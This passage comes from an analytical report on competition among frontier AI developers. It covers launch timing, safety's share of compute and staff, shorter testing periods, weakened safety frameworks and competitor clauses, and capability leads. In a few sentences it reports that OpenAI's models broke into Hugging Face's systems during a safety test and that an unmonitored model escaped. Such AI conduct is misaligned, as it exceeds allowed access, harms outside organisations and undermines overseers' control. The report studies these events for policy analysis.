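OpenAI disputed the connection. Fidji Simo, its chief executive of applications, told reporters that the code red had helped with the release but was not why the model was coming out that week (Kahn 2025, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*). She said OpenAI had worked on the model for many months. Outside companies had been testing it for several weeks, so a working version existed before Altman's memo.

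This is good evidence that neither Gemini 3 nor the code red caused OpenAI to build GPT-5.2. It is weaker evidence that neither affected the release date, because a company can finish a model for its own reasons and still hurry the launch. The Verge relied on unnamed sources, and Simo had an obvious interest in making OpenAI look calm. No public document shows the original schedule. The Verge also reported that OpenAI's planned dates often shift because of development problems, server capacity or rivals' announcements, so a move of a week or two would not have been unusual. IBTimes UK's *Sam Altman's OpenAI Rushes GPT-5.2 to Market After 'Code Red'* reported that some employees wanted to postpone the release to improve the model further. If so, OpenAI overruled them, which suggests that it could have released the model later.

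The code red probably affected how OpenAI allocated its staff and computing power more than it affected the launch date. Sun (2025) reports that the memo delayed work on AI agents and advertising, and Simo confirmed that the company had put more resources into ChatGPT. This supports prediction 1, that developers speed up after a rival's advance, at least for one product. But the resources came partly from OpenAI's other projects, and nothing shows that its total effort rose.

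The priorities in the memo also fit ordinary product competition better than a race to AGI. OpenAI wanted a faster, more reliable chatbot that users could customise. According to IBTimes UK, Altman acted because ChatGPT's traffic growth was slowing and he feared losing customers to Google. By delaying advertising, OpenAI gave up immediate revenue to keep users, as a firm would if it expected early customers to stay. A company racing for a decisive advantage would have had less reason to move staff from AI agents to improving a chatbot.

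### Launches on the same day

On 22 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna about an hour after Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, and a new price war*). *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI counters* (Riley, 2026) presented OpenAI's launch as a reply to Anthropic's. Earlier that year, on 5 February, OpenAI had launched GPT-5.3 Codex minutes after Anthropic released a model (Ropek, 2026, *OpenAI launches new agentic coding model*).

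Chance is a less plausible explanation here, but still a possible one. Suppose each company makes 12 notable launches a year, on random days out of 250 working days. They would share an average of 12 × 12/250, or 0.58, launch dates a year, and the chance of sharing two or more in a year is about 11%. If both always launch within the same three hours of the day, the chance that they launch within an hour of each other at least twice in a year is about 4%. But people noticed this pair because their launches coincided. Five developers make ten pairs, and if all of them launched monthly, at least one pair would have two such close launches in about one year in three.

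No report shows that either company moved its date in September. As after Kimi K3, the companies could have reacted only by changing when they published and what they charged. OpenAI had released the flagship GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and it often follows a flagship with cheaper versions, as it did with GPT-5.6. Anthropic's previous Opus model was about two months old. Both launches therefore fit the companies' usual schedules to within a few weeks, but those schedules don't explain the choice of day. OpenAI might have had its announcement ready and published it when Anthropic launched, or Anthropic might equally have heard that OpenAI was about to launch and gone first. If the companies briefed journalists in advance, the publication times they set would show which company fixed its plans first.

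The prices are also inconclusive. GPT-6 Sol cost $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, half the price of Opus 5.5 and half the promotional price of OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 Sol. This could have been a response to Opus 5.5, but OpenAI also cut the price of Luna by at least half, although Luna was already far cheaper than anything Anthropic launched that day. This suggests that OpenAI had planned a general price cut, perhaps with several competitors in mind. SpaceXAI had released Grok 4.7 the day before at $2 and $6.

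If one company did time its launch to the other's, it was probably competing for customers. Nolan (2026), in *What AI slowdown?*, notes that neither company was offering a major improvement in capability, and that both were trying to win businesses that had become more careful about AI spending. Ara Kharazian, the lead economist at the financial software company Ramp, called it a price war and said that technology markets had traditionally worked this way.

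## How much do developers invest in safety, and does the share fall as competition grows?

Launch dates and prices are public, but most safety spending is not, and company accounts do not report it separately. This makes prediction 2, that safety effort falls as competition intensifies, harder to test than prediction 1. Rough estimates exist for safety's share of compute, staff and publications, but only the publication counts cover more than one date.

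### What counts as safety work

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) found that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published 80 papers between January 2022 and July 2024 on making large-scale accidents and misuse of AI less likely. Of these, 31 were about better ways to train models with human feedback, 19 were about interpretability (the attempt to work out what a model's internal calculations mean), 10 were about robustness to unusual inputs, and 9 were about testing for dangerous capabilities.

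Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that there is no clear boundary between safety and capability research. For example, researchers first developed human feedback training to make AI safer. The technique trains a model towards answers that people rate highly, which also makes chatbots more useful, so a company that cared only about sales would pay for it. Classing the human feedback papers as product development would reduce the count of safety papers from 80 to 49.

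Race models are about safety work that slows a developer down. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit. Research that makes a product both safer and easier to sell doesn't reduce speed, and a racing developer would do it anyway. If a measured safety share includes a lot of such research, it can rise even while developers take fewer of the precautions that slow them down.

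A narrower count would cover only work that companies have little selfish reason to do. Delaney and colleagues considered whether each kind of research helped a company's reputation, prepared it for regulation or improved its products. They identified three neglected areas where they did not expect these incentives to grow much: small demonstrations of AI deception, risks from several AI systems interacting, and systems built to be safe from the start. The three companies had published three papers on these areas in two and a half years, too few to show a trend.

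### Compute

In September 2026 Anthropic proposed in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that the public should be able to see how developers allocate their compute, and gave a snapshot from inside the company. Safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's research and development compute between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

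A single week may not be typical, because the safety share can change even when the amount of safety work doesn't. If safety work uses 6 of 100 units of research compute and a training run using 40 units ends, the safety share rises from 6% to 10%. The labels are also approximate. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, notes that Anthropic sorted the week's work on a best-efforts basis, and that the company plans its compute as a single pool instead of tracking each task.

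The 6% is a share of research compute, so safety's share of all compute would be lower. In October 2026 Anthropic filed a registration statement, the document a US company publishes before selling shares to the public. Gan uses it to calculate that paying customers accounted for at most 38% of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 and at most 27% in the first half of 2026. The rest, at least 62% and 73%, covered research, model development, the company's own use of its models and free users. If paying customers accounted for the full 27% and everything else was research, safety would have used about 4.4% of all compute. If only half of all compute went to research, the figure would be 3%. Both calculations assume that the week in July was typical and that spending is a good measure of compute.

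Gan's simulations, including the one with three competing labs, assume a starting safety share of 5%. Gan lists Anthropic's 6% beside it for comparison, so the two figures are not independent estimates.

A larger share of compute also does not necessarily produce proportionally more safety. Gan assumes that half of what a lab learns about safety requires no dedicated compute, because it comes from sources such as watching models in use, and that the other half has diminishing returns to compute. Under these assumptions, doubling the share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth. Measuring compute also leaves out work that needs people more than chips, such as reading through a model's answers or planning for an emergency.

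Anthropic says it expects its figures would shift if developers coordinated on a slower pace. This suggests that its current allocation depends partly on its rivals, as prediction 2 requires. But the company was campaigning for such coordination at the time.

### OpenAI's pledge of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to research on controlling superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The promise didn't cover compute secured later, although many people took it to mean a fifth of everything OpenAI would have. Suppose OpenAI set aside a fifth of its 2023 compute throughout the four years, while its total doubled every year. The reserved part would be 5% of the total after two years and 1.25% after four, and would average about 3.7% over the whole period. OpenAI could therefore have kept its promise even if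 safety research received a small and falling share of its compute.

Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team the pledge was meant to supply, left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it. Leike wrote on X that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed people familiar with the team, that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused its requests for chips and that its allocation never came close to 20%. OpenAI did not publish how much compute the team received, and researchers elsewhere in the company also worked on safety, so the total it delivered is unknown.

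The episode is evidence that safety work can lose resources to other priorities inside a company when compute is scarce and competition is growing. It is weaker evidence that the safety share fell, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what the share was before the pledge. Leike's complaint that safety had come second to "shiny products" points to competition for customers at least as much as to a race for AGI.

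### Money

Company accounts show how much developers spend on research, but not how much goes to safety. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025. About $4.1 billion paid for research compute and $2.7 billion for running models for customers, which leaves $2.9 billion for staff and everything else. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai published detailed accounts when they went public in January 2026. Research compute made up 45% of MiniMax's expenses in the first nine months of 2025 and 59% of Z.ai's in the first half of that year. Epoch AI gives no safety figure for any of the three companies. Alignment researchers' salaries are included in staff costs, and compute for safety experiments is included in research compute.

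The accounts do show how safety's share of compute can change for reasons unrelated to safety. Epoch AI's estimates, which Gan cites, put research and development at about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025. If safety had taken 6% of research compute in both years, it would have fallen from 4.5% of all compute to 3% because more of the total went to customers. At Anthropic, the maximum share of compute that paying customers could have used fell from 38% to 27%, so the same calculation could make safety's share of the total rise. A claim that a developer's safety share rose or fell therefore means little unless it specifies the total being measured.

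### Staff

The best-known headcount comes from a March 2026 Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026). Olson called investment in safety roles "a rounding error" next to the money going into more powerful systems. Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, gives her figures as about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%.

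Mentat points out that the figure comes without a definition of safety. OpenAI accounts for about 200 of the 373, and xAI for two or three. A count of full-time specialists also misses engineers who spend part of their week on safety. The total of 11,000 presumably includes salespeople, lawyers and administrators. If half the workforce were researchers and engineers, and all the safety staff were among them, the share of technical staff would be 6.8%. A single count can't show whether the share was rising or falling.

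According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had moved dozens of technical staff from its core capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards in recent months. More than 100 others were now moving, including several of its most senior capability leads. More than 100 people is over a quarter of the safety staff that Olson counted at all four companies together. Either the move was very large or Anthropic defined safety work more broadly than she did, and probably both.

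Anthropic shifted staff towards safety during a close contest, and it also put off training its next model. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the leading US companies as rarely more than a few months apart. The shift counts against the simplest version of prediction 2. Amodei's stated reason fits prediction 6, that higher perceived risk means less risk-taking. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that events of the previous few months had convinced him that progress in capabilities had to slow so that work on the risks could keep up.

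There are two reasons not to read too much into the move. First, security staff protect a model's weights from thieves, which a developer in a race would also want because a stolen model could wipe out its lead. Second, Anthropic may have hired more people for capability work at the same time. The announcement gives the number of people who moved but not the size of either group afterwards, so the new safety share can't be calculated from it.

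### Publications

Publications are the only measure with a record of several years. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, published on 8 January 2026, covers 59 posts on OpenAI's blog from 2016 to 2025, 86 on Anthropic's from 2021 to 2025, and 233 papers in Google DeepMind's index, which begins in 2023. The study used a language model to estimate from each title the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. It then classified each item as safety or not and fitted a curve to each company's safety share over time.

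Anthropic's published share fell steadily, OpenAI's rose and Google DeepMind's rose slightly. All three companies faced growing competition, so if competition drove the share down everywhere, OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's should have fallen too. The results could still fit a race if the companies faced different amounts of pressure, which the study did not measure.

The data are also limited. OpenAI's 59 posts average about six a year, so reclassifying one post would change a typical year's share by 17 percentage points. Anthropic publishes much of its alignment research on a separate site that the count left out, which could explain part of the apparent decline. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* suggests another explanation, that Anthropic's product teams began to publish more. Google DeepMind's index includes many papers on science and other subjects unrelated to chatbots, which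 lowers its safety share. A short announcement and a year-long research project each count as one item.

Unpublished work is a larger problem, because companies hide some kinds of research more than others. Suppose a developer completes 20 safety projects and 80 capability projects every year. It publishes 15 safety projects and 45 capability projects, so its published safety share is 25%. When rivals get closer, it still publishes 15 safety projects but only 15 capability projects. The published safety share doubles to 50%, while the real share is still 20%.

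Developers guard capability research closely. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the evaluation group METR, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic removed from the report most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers advance faster.

But companies also have reasons not to publish safety work. Delaney and colleagues note that publishing some of it would help competitors improve their products or show attackers how to get around safeguards, and that writing a paper takes time. The bias can therefore be in either direction, and it may change with competition, which makes the effect of competition harder to measure.

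### What a falling share would mean

Even an accurate safety share would be hard to interpret, because it can fall while safety spending rises. Gan, citing the registration statement, reports that Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, four times the $1.39 billion it spent a year earlier. If safety compute had been 8% of the total in the 2025 quarter and had then tripled, its share would still have fallen to 6%.

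A race could cause such a drop in safety's share of spending if the company would have spent still more on safety without rivals. But the cost of training frontier models may have risen faster than the cost of useful safety experiments, many of which can use smaller models, and a monopolist would face the same costs. Spending to serve many new customers may also have reduced safety's share.

A falling share could be good policy. Gan works out how a regulator minimising the risk of catastrophe would divide one lab's compute, within limits on delay and on the services customers lose. The regulator would concentrate safety research early, because what is learned then reduces all later danger. Under his baseline assumptions, safety compute should fall by at least 10% a month relative to compute for serving customers, as long as nothing restricts either. Gan contrasts this with economic models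 in which a society devotes more to safety as it grows richer. So the share could fall or rise without any race, depending on which assumptions are right.

A rising share is also hard to interpret, because more capable models need more safeguards and new laws can require more testing. Competition may also push the share up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top", though he accepts that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom. His account is plausible because skilled researchers are scarce, but he has an interest in promoting it, and rivals could respond with visible gestures that barely slow them down.

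A proper test would need quarterly figures from each frontier developer for several years, with the same definitions throughout. Developers would have to report safety compute and safety staff both as totals and as shares, and separate work that also improves products from work that only reduces risk. Researchers could then use difference-in-differences to compare developers whose lead had just shrunk with those whose position had not changed in the same quarter. If race models are right, the developers whose lead had shrunk would spend less on safety than expected for their size and the power of their AI systems.

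Anthropic's measurements from one week in July 2026 could be the start of such a series, and the company plans to let outside evaluators monitor them. Its figures alone could show whether its safety effort changes when a rival catches up, but researchers would need the same figures from its competitors to tell whether it was reacting to the rival or to news that affected the whole industry.

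## Have testing and safety commitments weakened under competition?

A developer can reduce its safety effort without cutting its safety budget, by testing each model for less time or loosening its published safety rules. Most frontier developers now have a safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it does when it finds them. If prediction 2 is correct and safety effort falls as the contest tightens, developers will shorten their test periods and loosen their frameworks as rivals catch up.

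### Testing time

Testers had six months to examine OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, but only days to examine o3, released in April 2025, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. The newspaper relied on eight people familiar with the matter, and both OpenAI's own staff and outside groups had only days, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Some of these people said OpenAI was hurrying to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. Windows Central reports that OpenAI also rushed the tests of GPT-4o in 2024, without giving their length.

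METR, an outside evaluator, said it had "relatively little time" to test o3, and less than it had for its predecessor o1, according to TechTwisted's *AI Safety Concerns Rise as OpenAI's Testing Partner Reveals Limited Evaluation Time*. In July 2026, some outside testers told reporters that they now got days with a new model rather than the weeks they used to get. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* adds that they often share one connection to the model with other testers and soon hit its usage limits.

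These reports all suggest a change in the same direction, but they aren't directly comparable. The 2023 and 2025 figures are for one company, while the 2026 complaints come from outsiders who don't name the developers. GPT-4 was also the first model of its generation, whereas o3 followed a similar model that testers had already examined. There are also more launches now, and tests have become much more expensive to run, so outside testers would have less time for each model even if no developer were rushing.

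OpenAI responded that automated tests need less time. Four days after the Financial Times report, it published the second version of its safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Every new frontier model now goes through automated tests for which OpenAI has set warning scores in advance. If the model stays below those scores, an internal safety group may conclude that it needs no further safeguards. Slower tests, such as laboratory studies and attacks by human experts, take place when that group asks for them. OpenAI said it could now release better models more often and needed tests that could keep up.

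More frequent releases do not by themselves make up for shorter tests. SwiftAlerts counts five major OpenAI releases a year. At that rate, OpenAI would have to test each model for about five weeks to spend six months a year on testing. A few days per model is far less, so OpenAI's defence depends on how much of this work automation can replace.

For some dangers, automated testing can replace little of the slower work. A computer can put thousands of questions to a model overnight, but nobody can speed up a study in which volunteers attempt laboratory work with a model's help. Anthropic (2026) reports that its models now pass most of its quick biology tests. These tests therefore no longer show that the risk is low, though they don't show that it is high either. Longer studies take so much time that more powerful models are available before they finish. By this account, even returning to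 six months of testing might not establish how high the risk is. OpenAI wrote in 2026 that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, after one of its models had acted in unwanted ways during internal use.

The time before a public launch may also be the wrong thing to measure. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, argues that a dangerous model would already do harm during training or internal tests. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a safety test. If Hobbhahn is right, a developer that tests earlier in training could shorten the final round of testing without becoming less careful. But outsiders would find this earlier testing even harder to observe. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that access is voluntary, so testers have to stay on good terms with developers.

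The reports are fair evidence that OpenAI tested its models for less time as competition grew, and some of the people involved named competition as the reason. They are weaker evidence of a race for a decisive prize, since a company worried only about losing customers to Google would also have shortened its tests.

### What changed in the published rules

Frameworks are easier to study than test periods because old versions are still available. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected the frameworks of 12 developers, seven of whom had published at least two numbered versions. Zhu traced 710 commitments across 12 pairs of consecutive versions from those seven.

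Zhu counted as a commitment any statement in which a company binds itself to a practice, with wording from "must" down to "may". Zhu then checked whether each commitment in the older version had stayed the same, become stronger, become weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. A change counted as material if it altered what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how binding it is, what the company discloses or what follows from a result. For example, Google DeepMind once set a threshold at AI that would speed up research substantially, "e.g. 2x", compared with the rates of 2020 to 2024. The next version dropped the number and referred only to "historical rates".

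The frameworks have grown longer, but many of their original promises have become looser. Of the 536 commitments in the older versions, 230, or about 43%, became weaker, disappeared or moved elsewhere. Another 14% became stronger, and 43% did not change materially. The 230 make up 75% of the material changes to existing commitments, or 48% of all material changes if the 173 new commitments count as strengthening. A third of the new commitments came from Meta's 2026 revision alone, and a new promise to write a report may not be worth as much as an old promise to stop training.

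Zhu then checked whether developers' own accounts of their revisions identified each change. This part covers eight pairs, because xAI published no account of any of its four revisions. Of 392 material changes, the accounts omitted 30% and described another 34% only in general terms, so 64% were not fully identified. That share was higher for weakenings (70%) than for strengthenings (52%). Zhu does not conclude that companies were hiding anything, since the people who write such summaries may be proudest of what they have added.

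A version of Anthropic's language model Claude did the first round of coding. Zhu checked 244 of the 710 results individually, had the model repeat the work three times and re-examined the disputed cases. Two other Claude models then coded a sample of 50. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored at least 0.92 against Zhu's final codes on whether and how a commitment had changed, but only about 0.6 on whether the developer had announced the change. The usual minimum for even tentative conclusions is 0.667. The 75% figure is therefore more reliable than the 64% figure.

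No human other than Zhu coded the documents independently. About a third of the material changes come from Anthropic's frameworks. If Claude models treat Anthropic's documents differently from those of other developers, comparing one Claude model with another would not reveal it.

Even a perfect count would not show that competition caused the weakening, because the study does not measure competition. Early frameworks contained guesses about tests that hardly existed yet, and a company without rivals would have revised those guesses too. In 2024 Anthropic extended the maximum interval between its full evaluations from three months to six. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that the shorter interval had pushed teams to test often instead of testing well. That reason is plausible and unrelated to competition, although a company in a hurry would also have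 welcomed the change.

The timing of the changes offers little support for the idea that competition weakened commitments. Weakenings made up 78% of the changes to existing commitments in revisions completed before 2026 and 72% in later ones, even though more developers had reached the frontier by then. Google DeepMind's latest revision in the sample strengthened ten commitments and weakened six. A better test would separate commitments that slow a developer down, such as a promise to pause, from those that barely do, such as a promise to publish a summary. Competition should weaken the first kind sooner. Zhu has released the coded data, so other researchers could run this test.

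### Competitor clauses

A competitor clause in a developer's framework lets the developer's safeguards depend on what rivals have released. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found explicit or implicit references to competitors' models in at least six of the 13 frameworks that existed in October 2025.

OpenAI's clause, added in April 2025, allows it to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the facts, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and publicly announce the change. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

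Anthropic's first safety policy, from 2023, allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, the company could lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. If it did so, it promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

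Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". It dropped that line in September 2025. Its current *Frontier Safety Framework* uses softer wording, stating that the measures protect society only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection.

Under Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, first published in 2025, a model reached the critical threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, meaning that the catastrophe would not happen without that particular model. Once a rival had released a model that could do the same harm, Meta's model could hardly reach the threshold, even if Meta never decided to lower its standards. In April 2026, Meta replaced the framework with one that Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) describes as more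 rigorous.

These clauses can lower standards step by step even if nobody intends it. Suppose two developers start with equally strong safeguards, scored at 100. Neither can see everything the other does, so each judges the other's safeguards to be 10% weaker than they are. The first lowers its own to 90 to match. The second sees these as 81 and matches that. After five such steps, safeguards are down to 59. If each developer instead stays 5% above what it thinks the other does, as OpenAI's clause suggests, safeguards still fall to 75 after five steps. They stop falling only if the margin is more than about 11%, which is enough to cancel the error.

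Errors of this kind are likely. Williams and colleagues point out that companies struggle to assess even their own models and keep some of their safeguards secret. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter protections without knowing whether the model had passed the threshold that required them. A company under pressure may also be too ready to believe that its rivals are careless. OpenAI promises to confirm the facts rigorously, which would help, but its framework doesn't explain how.

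Even with perfect information, one careless newcomer could set the standard for everyone else. Williams and colleagues compare this to an airline asking a regulator for looser rules because a competitor has had more fatal accidents. The argument for matching a competitor's weaker safeguards is strongest for deliberate misuse, since a terrorist who can't get help from one model might use another. It is weaker for accidents, which become more common as more people use poorly protected models. It is weakest for loss of control. If one risky model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, adding a second like it roughly doubles the danger.

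OpenAI and Anthropic justified these clauses by arguing that strict safeguards at one company achieve little if another company creates the same danger, not by pointing to sales they might lose. That is close to the reasoning in race models, where a disaster caused by any competitor ruins everyone. But a firm that only wanted to avoid the cost of safeguards would also find this argument convenient. The clauses also only give permission, and are not evidence that any company has used it.

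### Anthropic's version 3.0

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its policy removed the requirement in earlier versions to pause training more powerful models if the company's safeguards could not keep up. PC Gamer quotes the original requirement. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what others do from a more ambitious list of measures for the whole industry, which Anthropic writes it cannot commit to following on its own.

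Anthropic gave several reasons. Its tests had often left it unsure whether a model had passed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. The political climate had turned against regulation. Some of the highest safeguards looked impossible for one company to implement alone. A RAND report had found that protecting models against the most capable state hackers was not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

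The remaining reason was competition. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace, and responsible developers would lose their ability to do safety research. Semafor reports that an Anthropic executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Firstpost, the company also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

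Anthropic's reversal is the most direct evidence that competition has weakened a safety commitment, because the company itself named competition as a reason. It had little to gain from doing so, since it had built its reputation on caution and critics accused it of breaking its word. But competition was one of several reasons, and Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. It gave up the commitment in anticipation of careless rivals, before any particular rival had forced it to.

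The Oxford model helps show when Anthropic's argument works. In the earlier example, with an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, the chance of disaster was 60%. Suppose a fixed rule commits the leader to complete precautions. A single rival can then win with a safety level just below 0.8 and has no reason to go lower, so the chance of disaster falls to about 20%. The leader loses the race, but everyone is safer. The rule makes everyone less safe, however, if a third team is only 0.05 behind the second. Those two then race each other, the second team's safety level falls to 0.05/0.5 = 0.1, and the chance of disaster rises to 90%.

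Fixed rules therefore do the most harm when several less careful developers are close together behind the careful one. Amodei describes the leading US companies as rarely more than a few months apart, which fits this case. It is less clear that the others are much less careful than Anthropic, and Anthropic has an obvious interest in believing that they are.

Version 3.0 also replaced the old competitor clause with new commitments that depend on competitors' capabilities and safeguards. If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make a strong safety case, it will match or exceed their standard, delaying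 if necessary. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to catch up but won't necessarily delay.

Anthropic's promise to pause under its old policy held unless a rival behaved badly. The new policy requires Anthropic to delay only if it is clearly ahead or its rivals demonstrably behave well, and neither condition will be met often when leads are short and developers guard their secrets. A rival that reads the new policy therefore has less reason to expect Anthropic to slow down first. This could matter in the middle region of Fudenberg and Koh's theory, where expectations about rivals decide whether firms race.

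Version 3.1 of the policy, from April 2026, made it explicit that Anthropic may pause whenever it thinks this appropriate (Anthropic, 2026), and later that year the company delayed training its next model. But rivals, employees and the public can no longer point to a rule that requires a pause.

### Where the rules have tightened

Other evidence points towards more safety commitments. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) records that 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to evaluate their models for severe risks, but only three had published detailed policies by then. By October 2025, 13 organisations had a policy. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published theirs within months of Anthropic's first, which Anthropic regards as a race to the top. Zhu's study of revisions misses this improvement because a company's first policy is not a revision.

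Developers have also promised more reporting. Anthropic now has to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. Meta published a safety report for its model Muse Spark in April 2026. More reporting gives outsiders more to check, though it does not prove that developers are doing more testing.

Legislators have made some of these promises compulsory. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a safety framework, and to publish and justify any material change within 30 days. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice must review their frameworks at least once a year, explain how and why each update changed them, and send the update to the EU's AI Office within five business days. OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework in May to explain how it meets both sets of requirements.

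Race models recommend rules that bind every rival, but these particular rules let developers decide most of what their frameworks promise. A company can still weaken a commitment as long as it explains why. Zhu found no improvement in openness after the California law took effect. Developers did not fully identify 60% of the changes in revisions made before the law and 67% in those made after. The difference means little, because only three of the earlier revisions and five of the later ones came with an account of the changes that could be checked. Zhu proposes requiring developers by law to list every material change and its direction.

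The strongest evidence against prediction 2 comes from OpenAI in August 2026. The company paused some training and announced stricter safeguards after the Hugging Face break-in and after finding that its coming model Astra might have reached the framework's highest danger level for cybersecurity. It also began rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI made new monitoring mandatory for all reinforcement learning on its most capable models. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power that the work requires, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), so this precaution slows OpenAI down, as race models assume.

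OpenAI accepted that cost while several rivals were close behind. This fits prediction 6, that developers take fewer risks when they think the danger is higher, although OpenAI also had its reputation to protect because its models had just broken into another firm's systems. OpenAI had not been running the monitoring on the model that escaped. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

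## How large are capability leads, and how long do they last?

Race models imply that a company can take precautions like OpenAI's without falling behind only if its lead is large enough. The Oxford model measures that lead in units of capability, but time is a more practical measure for real companies. A developer four months ahead of its nearest rival can spend four extra months on testing and still finish at the same time, if both otherwise work at the same speed.

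### From benchmark scores to months

Most estimates of leads in months start from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score. A single benchmark can't track progress for long because the best models soon answer nearly every question correctly. Developers also report results on different benchmarks. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) address both problems by giving each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. They assume that a model's result on a benchmark is 1/(1 + exp(−α(C − D))), which is 50% when C equals D, and choose the values that best fit all the known results. The paper used 1,324 results from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. For the ECI, Epoch AI rescales the capabilities so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

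Suppose two models have ECI scores of 165 and 160, and α is 0.2. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 162.5, they get 62% and 38% of the questions right, a gap of 24 percentage points. On an easier benchmark, with a difficulty of 147.5, they get 97% and 92%, a gap of 5 points. Unlike a simple average of benchmark results, the ECI corrects for benchmark difficulty.

We can convert a lead from points into months if we know how fast the best score rises. Epoch AI finds that it has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 174 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 169. If we round the rate to 15 points a year, this 5-point lead equals four months. When Epoch AI launched the index, 5 points also roughly corresponded to a doubling in the length of the tasks a model could complete.

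The gap's length in months depends heavily on the assumed pace of improvement. Ho and colleagues' margin of error for the pace was about 20% in either direction, which would put the gap between 3.3 and 4.9 months. At the 6 points a year that models without step-by-step reasoning achieved, the gap would be ten months. But the best score rose from 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 to 174 less than six months later, a pace of at least 23 points a year. At that pace, the gap would be about two and a half months.

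The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, a range equal to more than five months of progress. Adding new benchmarks also changes old scores slightly. Part of Fable 5.2's 5-point lead over GPT-6 Astra reflects its later release. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, which Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked second on its own index in November. GPT-6 Astra was level with Claude Fable 5.1 on the same index in September.

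### How long companies stay ahead

OpenAI's GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year after its release in March 2023, according to Epoch AI. The second-longest lead was o1's, at just over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the leading model has changed 17 times since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

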